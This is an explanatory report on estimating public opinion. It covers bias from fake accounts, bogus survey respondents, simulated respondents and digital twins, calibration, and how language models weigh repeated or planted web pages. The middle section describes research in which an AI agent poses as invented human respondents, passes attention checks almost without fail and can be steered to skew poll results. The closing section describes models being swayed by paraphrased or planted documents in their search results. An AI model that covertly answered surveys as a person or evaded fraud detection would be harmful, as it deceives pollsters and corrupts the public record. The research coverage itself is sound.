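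Post-stratification can make a few fake accounts much more influential. Suppose 950 of 1,000 real accounts belong to city dwellers and 50 to rural people, who are 40% of the population. Both groups are evenly split on a measure. If someone adds 25 fake rural supporters, support in the raw count rises only from 50% to 51%. But the fake accounts are now a third of the rural accounts, so rural support appears to be 67%, and the weighted estimate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 67%, or about 57%. Multilevel regression would reduce this effect by pulling the rural figure towards the average, but a fabricator still gains most by inventing people from groups that rarely post.

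The correction for overall support helps if fakes are spread evenly across the country, because it removes any excess of supporters, real or invented. It can do harm if the fakes are concentrated. Suppose ten states of equal size are all evenly split, with 100 real accounts in each, and one state also has 50 fake supporters. The national sample is then 52% supportive. Scaling it back to 50% keeps the national figure about right, but it leaves the targeted state at 65% and pushes the other nine down to 48%, when the true figure in every state is 50%.

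#### When the issue has no recorded outcome

Elections have polls and a vote count against which to check online samples, but many issues have neither. Suppose 80% of sampled users favour a measure, a ratio of four to one. If supporters are twice as likely to post as opponents, a ratio taken from an election, true support is 67%. But if supporters of this measure are five times as likely to post, true support is 44%, and a majority opposes it. The net neutrality comments suggest that the ratio can be far higher than five when one side is much more motivated.

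A recorded outcome on a related question helps a little in estimating opinion. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* uses vaccination rates to help estimate vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count. Bradley and colleagues tried something similar and had to consider several scenarios for how the survey's error was distributed. Suppose a survey finds 70% of people vaccinated, 15% willing and 15% hesitant, but records show that only 55% are vaccinated. The 15% wrongly counted as vaccinated must be either willing or hesitant. If they are all willing, hesitancy is 15%, and if they are all hesitant, it is 30%.

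A good national poll on an issue makes it possible to correct for the bias in online posts, but the posts are then no longer needed to estimate national opinion. A chatbot asked what Americans think of a carbon tax should therefore report such a poll, even one of 1,000 people, and should not adjust it towards the views in a million posts. Posts might still help show how states differ.

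## AI agents that answer online surveys

AI agents can also contaminate a genuine poll by answering it. Unlike Wedgewood, the pollster has run a real survey and has not chosen to use simulated respondents. Opt-in surveys are the most exposed because anyone can sign up and many of these surveys pay respondents for each completed questionnaire.

### What one agent could do

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers online surveys. In each run, a language model answered as an invented person with a given age, education, income, party and home state, and kept its answers consistent. For example, richer personas reported higher rents, and those over 65 reported spending no time at their children's sports matches.

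Survey firms use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick "disagree", to catch people who click without reading. Westwood tested an AI agent on 20 checks from published research, running each one 300 times. The agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. When asked to do something few people could do, such as quote the Constitution exactly, it almost always declined.

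These results are about the content of the answers. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without filling in live web forms, and he demonstrated the full process separately. He showed that a sensible answer no longer proves a person gave it, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on attention checks. He did not test whether the agent could join a commercial panel and remain on it.

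One extra instruction biased the agent's answers. Without it, the agent chose the Republican in the 2028 presidential election in 38% of runs. That rose to 97% when it was told to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. The personas' stated party barely changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties would not have noticed the bias.

Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other side reverse it. A lead that small is already unreliable, because chance alone typically moves the lead in a sample of that size by 2.5 points. Pushing the new leader's advantage beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to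 97 fake answers.

Polling averages are a bigger worry, because averaging tends to cancel out chance errors but not fake responses that all favour one side. Thirty fakes in a poll of 1,500 shift the lead by about two points. If five polls out of ten each contain that many, the average shifts by about one point, which can make a narrow lead look like a tie.

Agents with no political instructions would also distort polls. Westwood's agent favoured the Democrat by 56% to 38% when it had no such instructions. If copies of it made up 5% of the respondents in an otherwise evenly split poll, the Democrat would appear to lead by about a point. People are more likely to run these agents for money than for politics. Using Westwood's agent to complete a survey that pays $1.50 cost about five cents.

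### How many agents real surveys contain

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that it is much easier for an AI agent to complete one survey from a link than to take part in a survey panel. A panel member needs an account with a credible history, and the better platforms compare behaviour and devices across many surveys. This distinction is sound, although one of the critics works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is too broad, because he released the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them.

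Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how common agents are, and they disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon et al., 2026) surveyed 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

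Prolific funded that study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems in a trial and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the trial covered only five systems and can't show how well the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that outside researchers cannot check the tool.

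*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to distinguish people from AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

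Real people can fail these tests too, so the failure rates don't directly measure the share of agents. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly fail 2.4% of real people, the formula used earlier for flagged social media accounts gives about 4% agents on Prolific and 8% on CloudResearch. But paid participants at home may fail more often than people tested in person. If 6% of Prolific's real users fail, the tests provide no evidence of agents there. If the tests miss some agents, the true rates are higher. The two studies suggest that agents made up between almost none and several per cent of respondents on the better platforms, and that MTurk is unsafe for measuring opinion.

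Survey participants who get help from a chatbot seem to be more common than agents. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants in July and August 2025 and looked for signs such as pasted text. They estimated that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but more than 80% on MTurk, had used a language model for at least one written answer. They saw no browser-operating agents, which were not yet widely available. Someone who pastes in a written answer may still answer multiple-choice questions honestly, so this probably distorts a poll's percentages less than an agent would.

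The number of AI agents found in online surveys may not stay low, and capable agents are hard to detect. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, although the agents' behaviour still left traces. False alarms also happen. One research team suggested that bots were already in its Prolific data, but later conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its evidence did not establish this.

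Some supposed bots have turned out to be people. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to supposedly American MTurk users with a record of bad data. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% of them used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that people were using the accounts.

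### Three ways to remove bogus respondents

Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested three ways to remove them from an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults conducted on 14–19 November 2024.

*Trap questions* covered four things that almost nobody has done, such as using Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. The study flagged anyone who said they had done at least one of the four.

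*Prescreening* was an automated service from CloudResearch. It asks a few short questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device and location.

*Voter-file matching* collected each respondent's name and address, looked them up in a commercial database of nearly all registered US voters, and removed everyone without a match.

Nobody knew which respondents were really bogus, so Mercer compared the signs of bad data that remained after each method:

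| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical or apparently AI-written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average gain for an answer from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

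Voter-file matching made the data worse because it mostly removed honest people. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of those who declined had said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The rate was still 12% among matched respondents, because some bogus respondents had supplied details, possibly someone else's, that matched a real voter. Matching also discards people who are not registered to vote, which matters little in an election poll but a lot in a survey of all adults.

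Trump won the popular vote by about two points, so the unscreened tie in the last row of the table was closer to the truth than any of the screened results, but only because two errors offset each other. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. Ignoring weights, the published figures imply that people flagged by the trap questions favoured him by about 14 points. Removing them left nothing to offset the excess of Harris supporters.

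Mercer doubts that bogus respondents always lean Republican. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Many may name whoever won. A pollster can't count on that tendency to offset other errors in a question about a carbon tax, because the question has no winner.

The fieldwork took place before today's agents existed. Only about 1% of the written answers looked machine-made, and their style was easy to spot. Trap questions worked well because the bogus respondents of 2024 said yes to absurd things. Westwood's agent never did, so a survey full of such agents could pass the same test perfectly.

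### Why rare answers suffer most

If 5% of respondents say yes to everything, and 2% of the public holds some view, the poll will show 5% plus 2% of the remaining 95%, or 6.9%. The view appears more than three times as common as it is, and nearly three-quarters of the yes answers come from respondents who say yes to everything. If half the public held the view, the same respondents would raise the figure only from 50% to 52.5%. In general, if a share b of respondents always say yes and a share p of the public holds the view, the poll overstates the view's share by b × (1 − p).

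Bogus respondents can also create a false generation gap. Many claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups and send them more surveys. Suppose a sample of 1,000 includes 200 people who say they are under 30, and 50 of the 1,000 are bogus, half of whom claim to be under 30. If all 50 endorse a view that only 2% of real respondents in each age group hold, the survey will show 14% support among the young and 5% among everyone else.

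Published polls have gone wrong in this way. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls this result almost certainly wrong, and it did not replicate when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the question. In another opt-in survey, 12% of young respondents said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026).

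The British case in that article lasted longer. A YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, found that monthly churchgoing had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, with a striking rise among young adults. The British Social Attitudes survey, which samples addresses at random, found that the share of adults who were churchgoing Christians had fallen from 12% to 9%. YouGov first checked its data and found no problem. It later identified enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result by a few points, and the Bible Society retracted the study in March 2026. The reported rise was only four points. If real attendance had stayed at 8%, about 4% of respondents falsely claiming to attend would have produced the 12%.

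AI agents may cause a different error. An agent that gives only plausible answers will rarely claim an unusual belief, so its responses would make a survey slightly understate rare views and would pull other results towards its model's estimate of a typical answer.

### Recruiting people by post

Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random and invites people by letter, which keeps out fraudsters because nobody can volunteer. Its *Q&A* (2026) compares what a cheater could earn from opt-in surveys and from Pew's panel. Five fake accounts that each took 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives an average of $11 for each, so cheating with AI would earn about $22 a month.

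An attacker who wants to change a survey's result may not care about the money, but would still need invitations. If 3% of invited people answer, as in the Pew survey described earlier, and an agent always answers, the attacker would need to control about 0.03% of US home addresses, or tens of thousands, to supply 1% of the respondents. Westwood thinks samples recruited by address are probably immune to this kind of attack.

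Address-recruited panels are expensive because the pollster has to pay for letters, higher rewards and telephone interviews with people who won't answer online, and falling response rates raise the cost further. They are still open to nonresponse error, although the panel in the vaccination study came much closer to the official count than Facebook's survey did. Bad weighting can also ruin a well-recruited sample.

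Opt-in polls are often adequate for a simple question about all adults. Pew accepts, for example, that opt-in and probability-based polls may give similar results on approval of the president. Opt-in suppliers also vary in quality. Pew's test used a marketplace that pools respondents from many sources, and Gordon and colleagues found that platforms with their own panels produced better data than marketplaces. Those platforms also cost the least per acceptable response.

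### What to look for in a methods statement

A language model that retrieves a poll should first find out how people got into the sample. It should look for "probability-based", "address-based sampling" or a plain statement that the firm selected people at random. "Nationally representative" and "weighted to the census" can also describe an opt-in sample. Pew Research Center found that methods statements for the British opt-in surveys typically did not make clear that respondents had signed themselves up. If a statement doesn't mention random selection, a model should assume there was none.

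For a probability sample, the model should look for the cumulative response rate and the weighting variables. For an opt-in sample, it should look for the supplier, the screening method and the share of respondents removed. Voter-file matching is not a reason to trust a poll more. A statement that no bad respondents remain is also not very informative. Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 2,015 US adults in October through a panel recruited by address, and at first reported that nobody had chosen a fictitious AI service from its list. It corrected this on 1 December because the polling firm, Ipsos, had a practice of removing anyone who chose the fake service and only then delivering the data. The results did not change, but readers could not tell from the reported zero how many people had failed the check.

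Outsiders cannot verify most of what a polling firm says about its fraud detection. The Bible Society asked YouGov about its methods, but had no access to the firm's fraud-detection tools. A model should therefore pay as much attention to what the poll asked as to the firm's statement about its methods. If an opt-in poll finds that 58% of adults favour a measure, support is probably widespread. But if it finds that 9% of adults under 30 support political violence, a model should look for a poll with a randomly recruited sample, and should not report the 9% as an estimate if it can't find one.

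## Simulated respondents and what the model remembers of past polls

The agents in the previous section answered surveys covertly, but some pollsters and market researchers now openly use language models in place of people. Gallup, one of the oldest US polling firms, has begun researching whether this could work for its business, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns (2026). They wrote the report for Verasight, a US company that sells surveys of real people. When a chatbot finds no poll on a question, it can also produce a figure without asking anyone. Either way, the answers come from what the model retained from its training data, which includes many published polls.

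### Two ways to get a figure from memory

A user who wants to know whether US adults think Washington, DC should become a state can ask a model directly for the distribution of answers, and it might reply that 45% are in favour, 42% are opposed and 13% are unsure. Alternatively, a program can describe 1,000 people to the model, one at a time, such as a 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who left school at 18. It tells the model to answer as each person would, then counts the answers. Researchers call these imagined people *simulated respondents*, and the whole group a silicon sample. A simulated respondent built from one real person's data is a *digital twin*.

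Simulation looks more like a survey than direct estimation does, and it produces the same kind of data file, with one row for each respondent. The descriptions of respondents come from census records or earlier surveys, but the answers come from the model rather than the public. Morris and colleagues call simulated samples "predictions, not measurements of public opinion", which is equally true of direct estimates.

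Simulation attracted wide interest after a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues. They described participants in the American National Election Studies to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had it predict how each had voted for president. Across three elections, the predictions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real votes, according to *AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's online review of the field. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with Pew surveys in the same year and found that they reflected some groups' opinions well and others' poorly, as Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) recount in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*

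In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT pose as various people and rate 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated people's ratings varied less than real people's.

### Direct estimates are usually better

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods on the same questions in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 real distributions to predict. For each one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the question 20 times as a member of the group. In separate requests, it estimated the whole distribution of the group's answers.

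The direct estimate was closer than the simulation to the real distribution in 77% of cases. It was also closer to the group's average answer in 73% of cases, and the average improvement was about a tenth of the length of the answer scale. It took one request, compared with 20 for the simulation.

Simulation did worse mainly because the model kept giving the most likely answer. If 60% of conservative white women support a measure, "support" is the best guess for any one of them, so a model that gives its best guess 20 times will produce 100% support. Gong and colleagues found many groups in which all 20 answers were identical. This uniformity helped simulation in the few cases where real people were nearly unanimous, because the direct estimates tended to spread the answers slightly too widely.

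The accuracy of direct estimates was also easier to predict. A statistical model that used only the question and the group explained about half of the variation in error on questions it had not seen, but the same approach failed completely for simulated samples. A chatbot could therefore learn, to some extent, which of its direct estimates to doubt more. In this study, those included estimates for conservatives.

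Morris and colleagues provide some further support for direct estimates. They told a model to research the question and predict the national distribution, then moved their simulated results halfway towards its estimate. This improved accuracy, especially on difficult questions about recent events, but because the model did research, the improvement did not come from memory alone.

Direct estimates can still be very wrong. Parikh and colleagues analysed predictions that nine model configurations made almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt asked what percentage of voters would tell exit pollsters that they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's rating. Their median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the average of five real polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o put it above 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller,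 at 5 to 10 points, with some estimates too high and others too low. Models with internet access were not consistently better.

These were 2024 models. The comparison is imperfect because three of the five polls covered all adults instead of voters, but that could explain only a few points, not a rating above 80%. Every model erred in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would not have removed the error.

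### Pew's test and the problem of group differences

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

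Verasight's researchers found the opposite problem when they simulated voters in the 2026 midterms. The simulated groups differed in the right direction but by too little. In their earlier report, Morris and colleagues found that simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split.

The way the model answers may explain much of this disagreement. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a measure. If every simulated person gives their group's most likely answer, the groups will come out at 100% and 0%, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 100. Verasight instead had the model give a probability for each answer. This avoids false unanimity, but the probabilities can be too evenly spread. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a measure, and the model gives each Democrat a 75% chance of supporting it and each Republican a 25% chance, the gap will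 shrink from 80 points to 50.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the national figure. In that example, if the two parties are the same size, national support is 50% in both the real data and the simulation, even though the simulation is wrong by 15 points for each party. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern, with an average error of 6.6 points for all adults but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. An accurate national figure is therefore weak evidence that a simulation's breakdown by party, age or race is right.

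### A forecast of 14 Senate races

Simulations of past elections are hard to judge because the model may have read the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by testing forecasts that the researchers finalized five weeks before the vote.

They began with a breakdown of the population into 21 million cells, of the kind used in post-stratification. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 simulated people for each of 14 states with competitive races. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated how likely each person was to vote for each candidate. The researchers compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day, using preliminary results as of November 5:

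| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared total error equals the squared average lean plus the squared remaining error. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the simulation and the polls came from the simulation's larger Republican lean. The adjustment to the 2024 results may have caused this lean by making the simulated electorate too much like that year's. The simulation was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

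The polls did better, but 14 races in a single election are too few for one extra correct winner to mean much. The simulation's result is fairly respectable for a method that interviewed nobody about these races. However, 2026 was a poor year for polls, and elections suit simulation unusually well because party loyalty predicts most votes. Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario for the method". Some of the simulation's accuracy probably also came from the 2024 results built into it, which a forecaster could have used without a language model.

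Verasight has a commercial interest in this result because it sells human surveys. Finalizing the forecasts in advance left less room for bias, though the company still chose which simulation method to test. Pew also depends on interviewing people, and Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, says Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Gong and colleagues are more hopeful about AI polling, but they also found that simulated individuals performed badly.

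### The best results for simulation

In their June report, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The average errors varied widely, as these examples show:

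| Subject of the question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would support for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 points |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 points |
| The federal budget | 11.0 points |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

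The results for the vote and Trump's approval are impressive, given that chance alone would put a random sample of 1,000 off by an average of about 1.3 points when opinion is evenly split. But pollsters ask these two questions constantly, so a good estimate was already available. The simulation was also more expensive than it seems, since the 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel.

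Non-political questions were harder. In an earlier Verasight study with GPT-5.2, the average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects, some of them political.

Digital twins have produced more encouraging results for individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the twins achieved 85% "relative accuracy", which is a twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers when they retake the survey, a twin that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%.

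*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* then tested twins on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. Each of the 1,784 twins drew on about 128,000 characters of information about the person it simulated, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the published version. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for one given nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Most of the improvement over random answers therefore came from the model's general knowledge about people, and the long personal record added almost nothing beyond the 14 facts.

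The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. They tended to answer reasoning tests too rationally and to agree too readily that most people can be trusted. Errors like these bias estimates of public opinion because they don't cancel out when researchers add up the answers.

Simulated respondents have also done well in market research. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which simulated shoppers achieved about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. The study used 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. But *Synthetic respondents*, another online review, explains that this score was for ranking products, and that the simulated answers varied too little to measure absolute levels of interest. A ranking may be enough for a company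 choosing between ten toothpastes, but not for someone who wants to know how many Americans support DC statehood.

### Telling memory from inference

A model may estimate Trump's approval rating accurately because it memorized published ratings during training, or because it inferred the rating from what it learned about how different kinds of people think. Only inference helps with a question that nobody has polled, but a test on a question that has already been polled cannot show which one the model used.

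Questions that are new to the model are a better test. In Verasight's first study, GPT-4o-mini was about four points off on Trump's approval. On a new question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homebuilding, it put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. GPT-5.4's largest error in the June study was on a question about events after its training ended. In both cases the familiar questions were also more partisan, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory.

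Even careful tests can leave doubt about whether the model has seen the results. The survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. They think the model is unlikely to have seen the results for their 20 groups, but it may have seen national results and adjusted them for each group. A cleaner test on issues will be possible when the 2026 Cooperative Election Study is published, because Verasight has already simulated answers to several of its questions.

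Remembering a good poll is useful, but the remembered number may be missing its date, question wording and pollster. If support for a measure was 48% when a model's training data ended and has since fallen to 40%, an accurate memory is now eight points too high. Without the pollster's name, the model also has no way to distinguish a Pew result from one by a firm like Wedgewood. It is better to search for the published poll, which supplies the missing details.

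Simulation makes these weaknesses harder to see, because answers drawn from one model's memory look like a large sample. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The usual margin of error would have shrunk from 4.4 points to 1.4. That would have been as misleading as it was for Facebook's vaccination survey, because most of the error came from the model, and all the simulated respondents share the model's errors.

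### Checking whether a model's confidence is justified

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out right. It applies to both the distributions a model predicts and the intervals it puts around them.

A predicted distribution is calibrated if people give each answer about as often as the model predicts. To check this, researchers can take many questions and collect every answer that the model predicted about 80% of people would give. If good polls show that an average of 80% of people give those answers, the model is calibrated at that level. If the average is only 65%, the model is making opinion look more one-sided than it is.

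This check can miss errors that cancel out across questions, so researchers also compare distributions one question at a time. Comparing averages is not enough. If 40% of the public oppose a measure, 20% are neutral and 40% support it, a model that predicts everyone is neutral gets the average exactly right but the distribution badly wrong. Gong and colleagues therefore used a form of *earth mover's distance*, which measures how many people would have to change their answers, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, 80% of people would have to move half the length of the scale, which gives a distance of 0.4. A prediction of 30% opposed, 20% neutral and 50% in support gets the average slightly wrong, but its distance is only 0.1.

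A model's intervals are calibrated if they contain the true figure as often as their stated confidence level implies. If a model gives 80% intervals for 20 questions, about 16 of them should contain the true figure. If only 11 do, the intervals are too narrow. The Twitter-based election estimates described earlier had this fault. Width matters too, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true figure but is useless as an estimate.

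Past errors suggest how wide an interval should be. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, a 90% interval should extend about twice the average error in each direction. For the June simulation, that would be about 4 points either way on Trump's approval and about 14 on a typical question from the full set of 16. At the error rate of the 52-question study, it would be about 30 points either way, so the interval around an estimate of 50% would run from about 20% to 80%. These widths are rough and apply only to questions similar to those in the tests.

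### Correcting predictions with real answers

A wider interval admits that a model may be wrong but leaves its estimate where it was. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects the estimate by combining a model's predictions for many people with real answers from a few:

1. The model predicts how everyone in a large list that represents the target population would answer. On average, it predicts 62% support.
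2. A pollster asks a random sample of those people, and 54% are in favour. The model had predicted 61% for the same people.
3. The model was 7 points too high where the pollster could check it, so the pollster subtracts 7 from 62 and reports 55%.

In symbols, with P for the predicted share and A for the actual one,

corrected estimate = P(everyone) + A(people asked) − P(people asked) = 62 + 54 − 61 = 55

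The sum also equals the survey's 54% plus the one-point difference between the two predictions. The pollster raises the survey result because the model predicts slightly more support among everyone than among the people in the sample. The general level of the model's predictions has no effect. If it had predicted 82% for everyone and 81% for the people in the sample, the corrected estimate would still be 55%.

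The survey therefore determines the level of support, and the model can only make the estimate more precise. How much it helps depends on the correlation, r, between predicted and actual answers across individuals. With a very large list and a well-tuned correction, n interviews are about as informative as n / (1 − r²) interviews would be without the model. If r is 0.8, 500 interviews are as informative as about 1,390. In the 19 studies, the average correlation between the digital twins' answers and those of the people they were modeled on was only about 0.2, according to InternetUA. At that level, the predictions add the equivalent of about 20 interviews to a survey of 500.

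Tuning means applying only part of the model's adjustment when its predictions correlate weakly with real answers. If the correlation is 0.2 and the predictions vary as much as real answers do, the pollster should add about 0.2 points instead of a full point, for an estimate of 54.2%. Adding the full point would make the estimate less precise than the survey alone.

Errors in the survey also carry over into the corrected estimate. If supporters are more likely to respond for reasons that the model does not account for, both the 54% and the corrected figure are too high. AI agents among the respondents would cause a different error. If they made up a tenth of the sample and answered as the model predicted, with 61% in favour, the survey would show 54.7% instead of 54%. The model would then look more accurate than it was, and the corrected estimate would rise to 55.7%.

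A chatbot usually cannot apply this correction itself, because it has no respondents to question and a published percentage does not include individual answers. If its direct estimates had been about 7 points too high on ten similar questions with good polls, it could make a cruder correction by subtracting 7 points from its estimate on an eleventh. That assumes the new estimate has the same error, which is risky when one simulation's errors ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points.

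## How models weigh copied and planted web pages

A model that searches for a poll usually finds several pages and has to combine them into one answer. These pages often repeat the same survey, which can appear in a press release, a dozen news stories and a row in each aggregator's table. A model that treats the copies as independent confirmation will be too confident in a good poll and badly misled by a fake one. Several research teams tested for this mistake in 2026. Others planted false text in models' search results and measured how much of it reached the answers.

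### Whether repetition changes an answer

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces the GroupQA dataset, built from 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. It includes 15,058 documents found through Google searches for both answers, about nine per question. Models received one paragraph from each document, without its web address or date.

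The main experiment used 200 of the questions. A model first answered from memory, then received up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer. The documents were distinct in one version and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Model | Answers reversed by distinct documents | Answers reversed by paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
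| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewording one document reversed more answers than supplying distinct documents. With 200 questions, a six-point gap in one model could be chance, but all four models showed a gap in the same direction. Part of the gap may come from style, since an OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases and ordinary web authors wrote the distinct documents.

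Distinct documents worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better in larger numbers. Among the answers that changed, it took an average of about 1.4 distinct documents or about two paraphrases to change the average model's answer.

Ordinary search results are less one-sided than this. When models received the full mix of documents for and against, they changed only 10% to 22% of their answers. Repetition also had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. Llama then gave more weight to distinct documents, although paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on the smaller models.

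Asking a model which source most affected its answer is an unreliable way to find out. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find which one most affected Llama's answer, and Llama identified that document for only 26% of questions. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so GroupQA shows that the mistake is possible but not how often the best current models make it.

### What ten related documents are worth

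The harm from repetition depends on source dependence, or how far the documents share an origin. A formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler converts k dependent documents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two documents. If each document gives an estimate whose error has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. The average of k estimates with correlated errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

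| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 documents | 10 documents | 100 documents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, ten documents provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more documents can never raise that figure above 2. A model that treated the ten as independent would give an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

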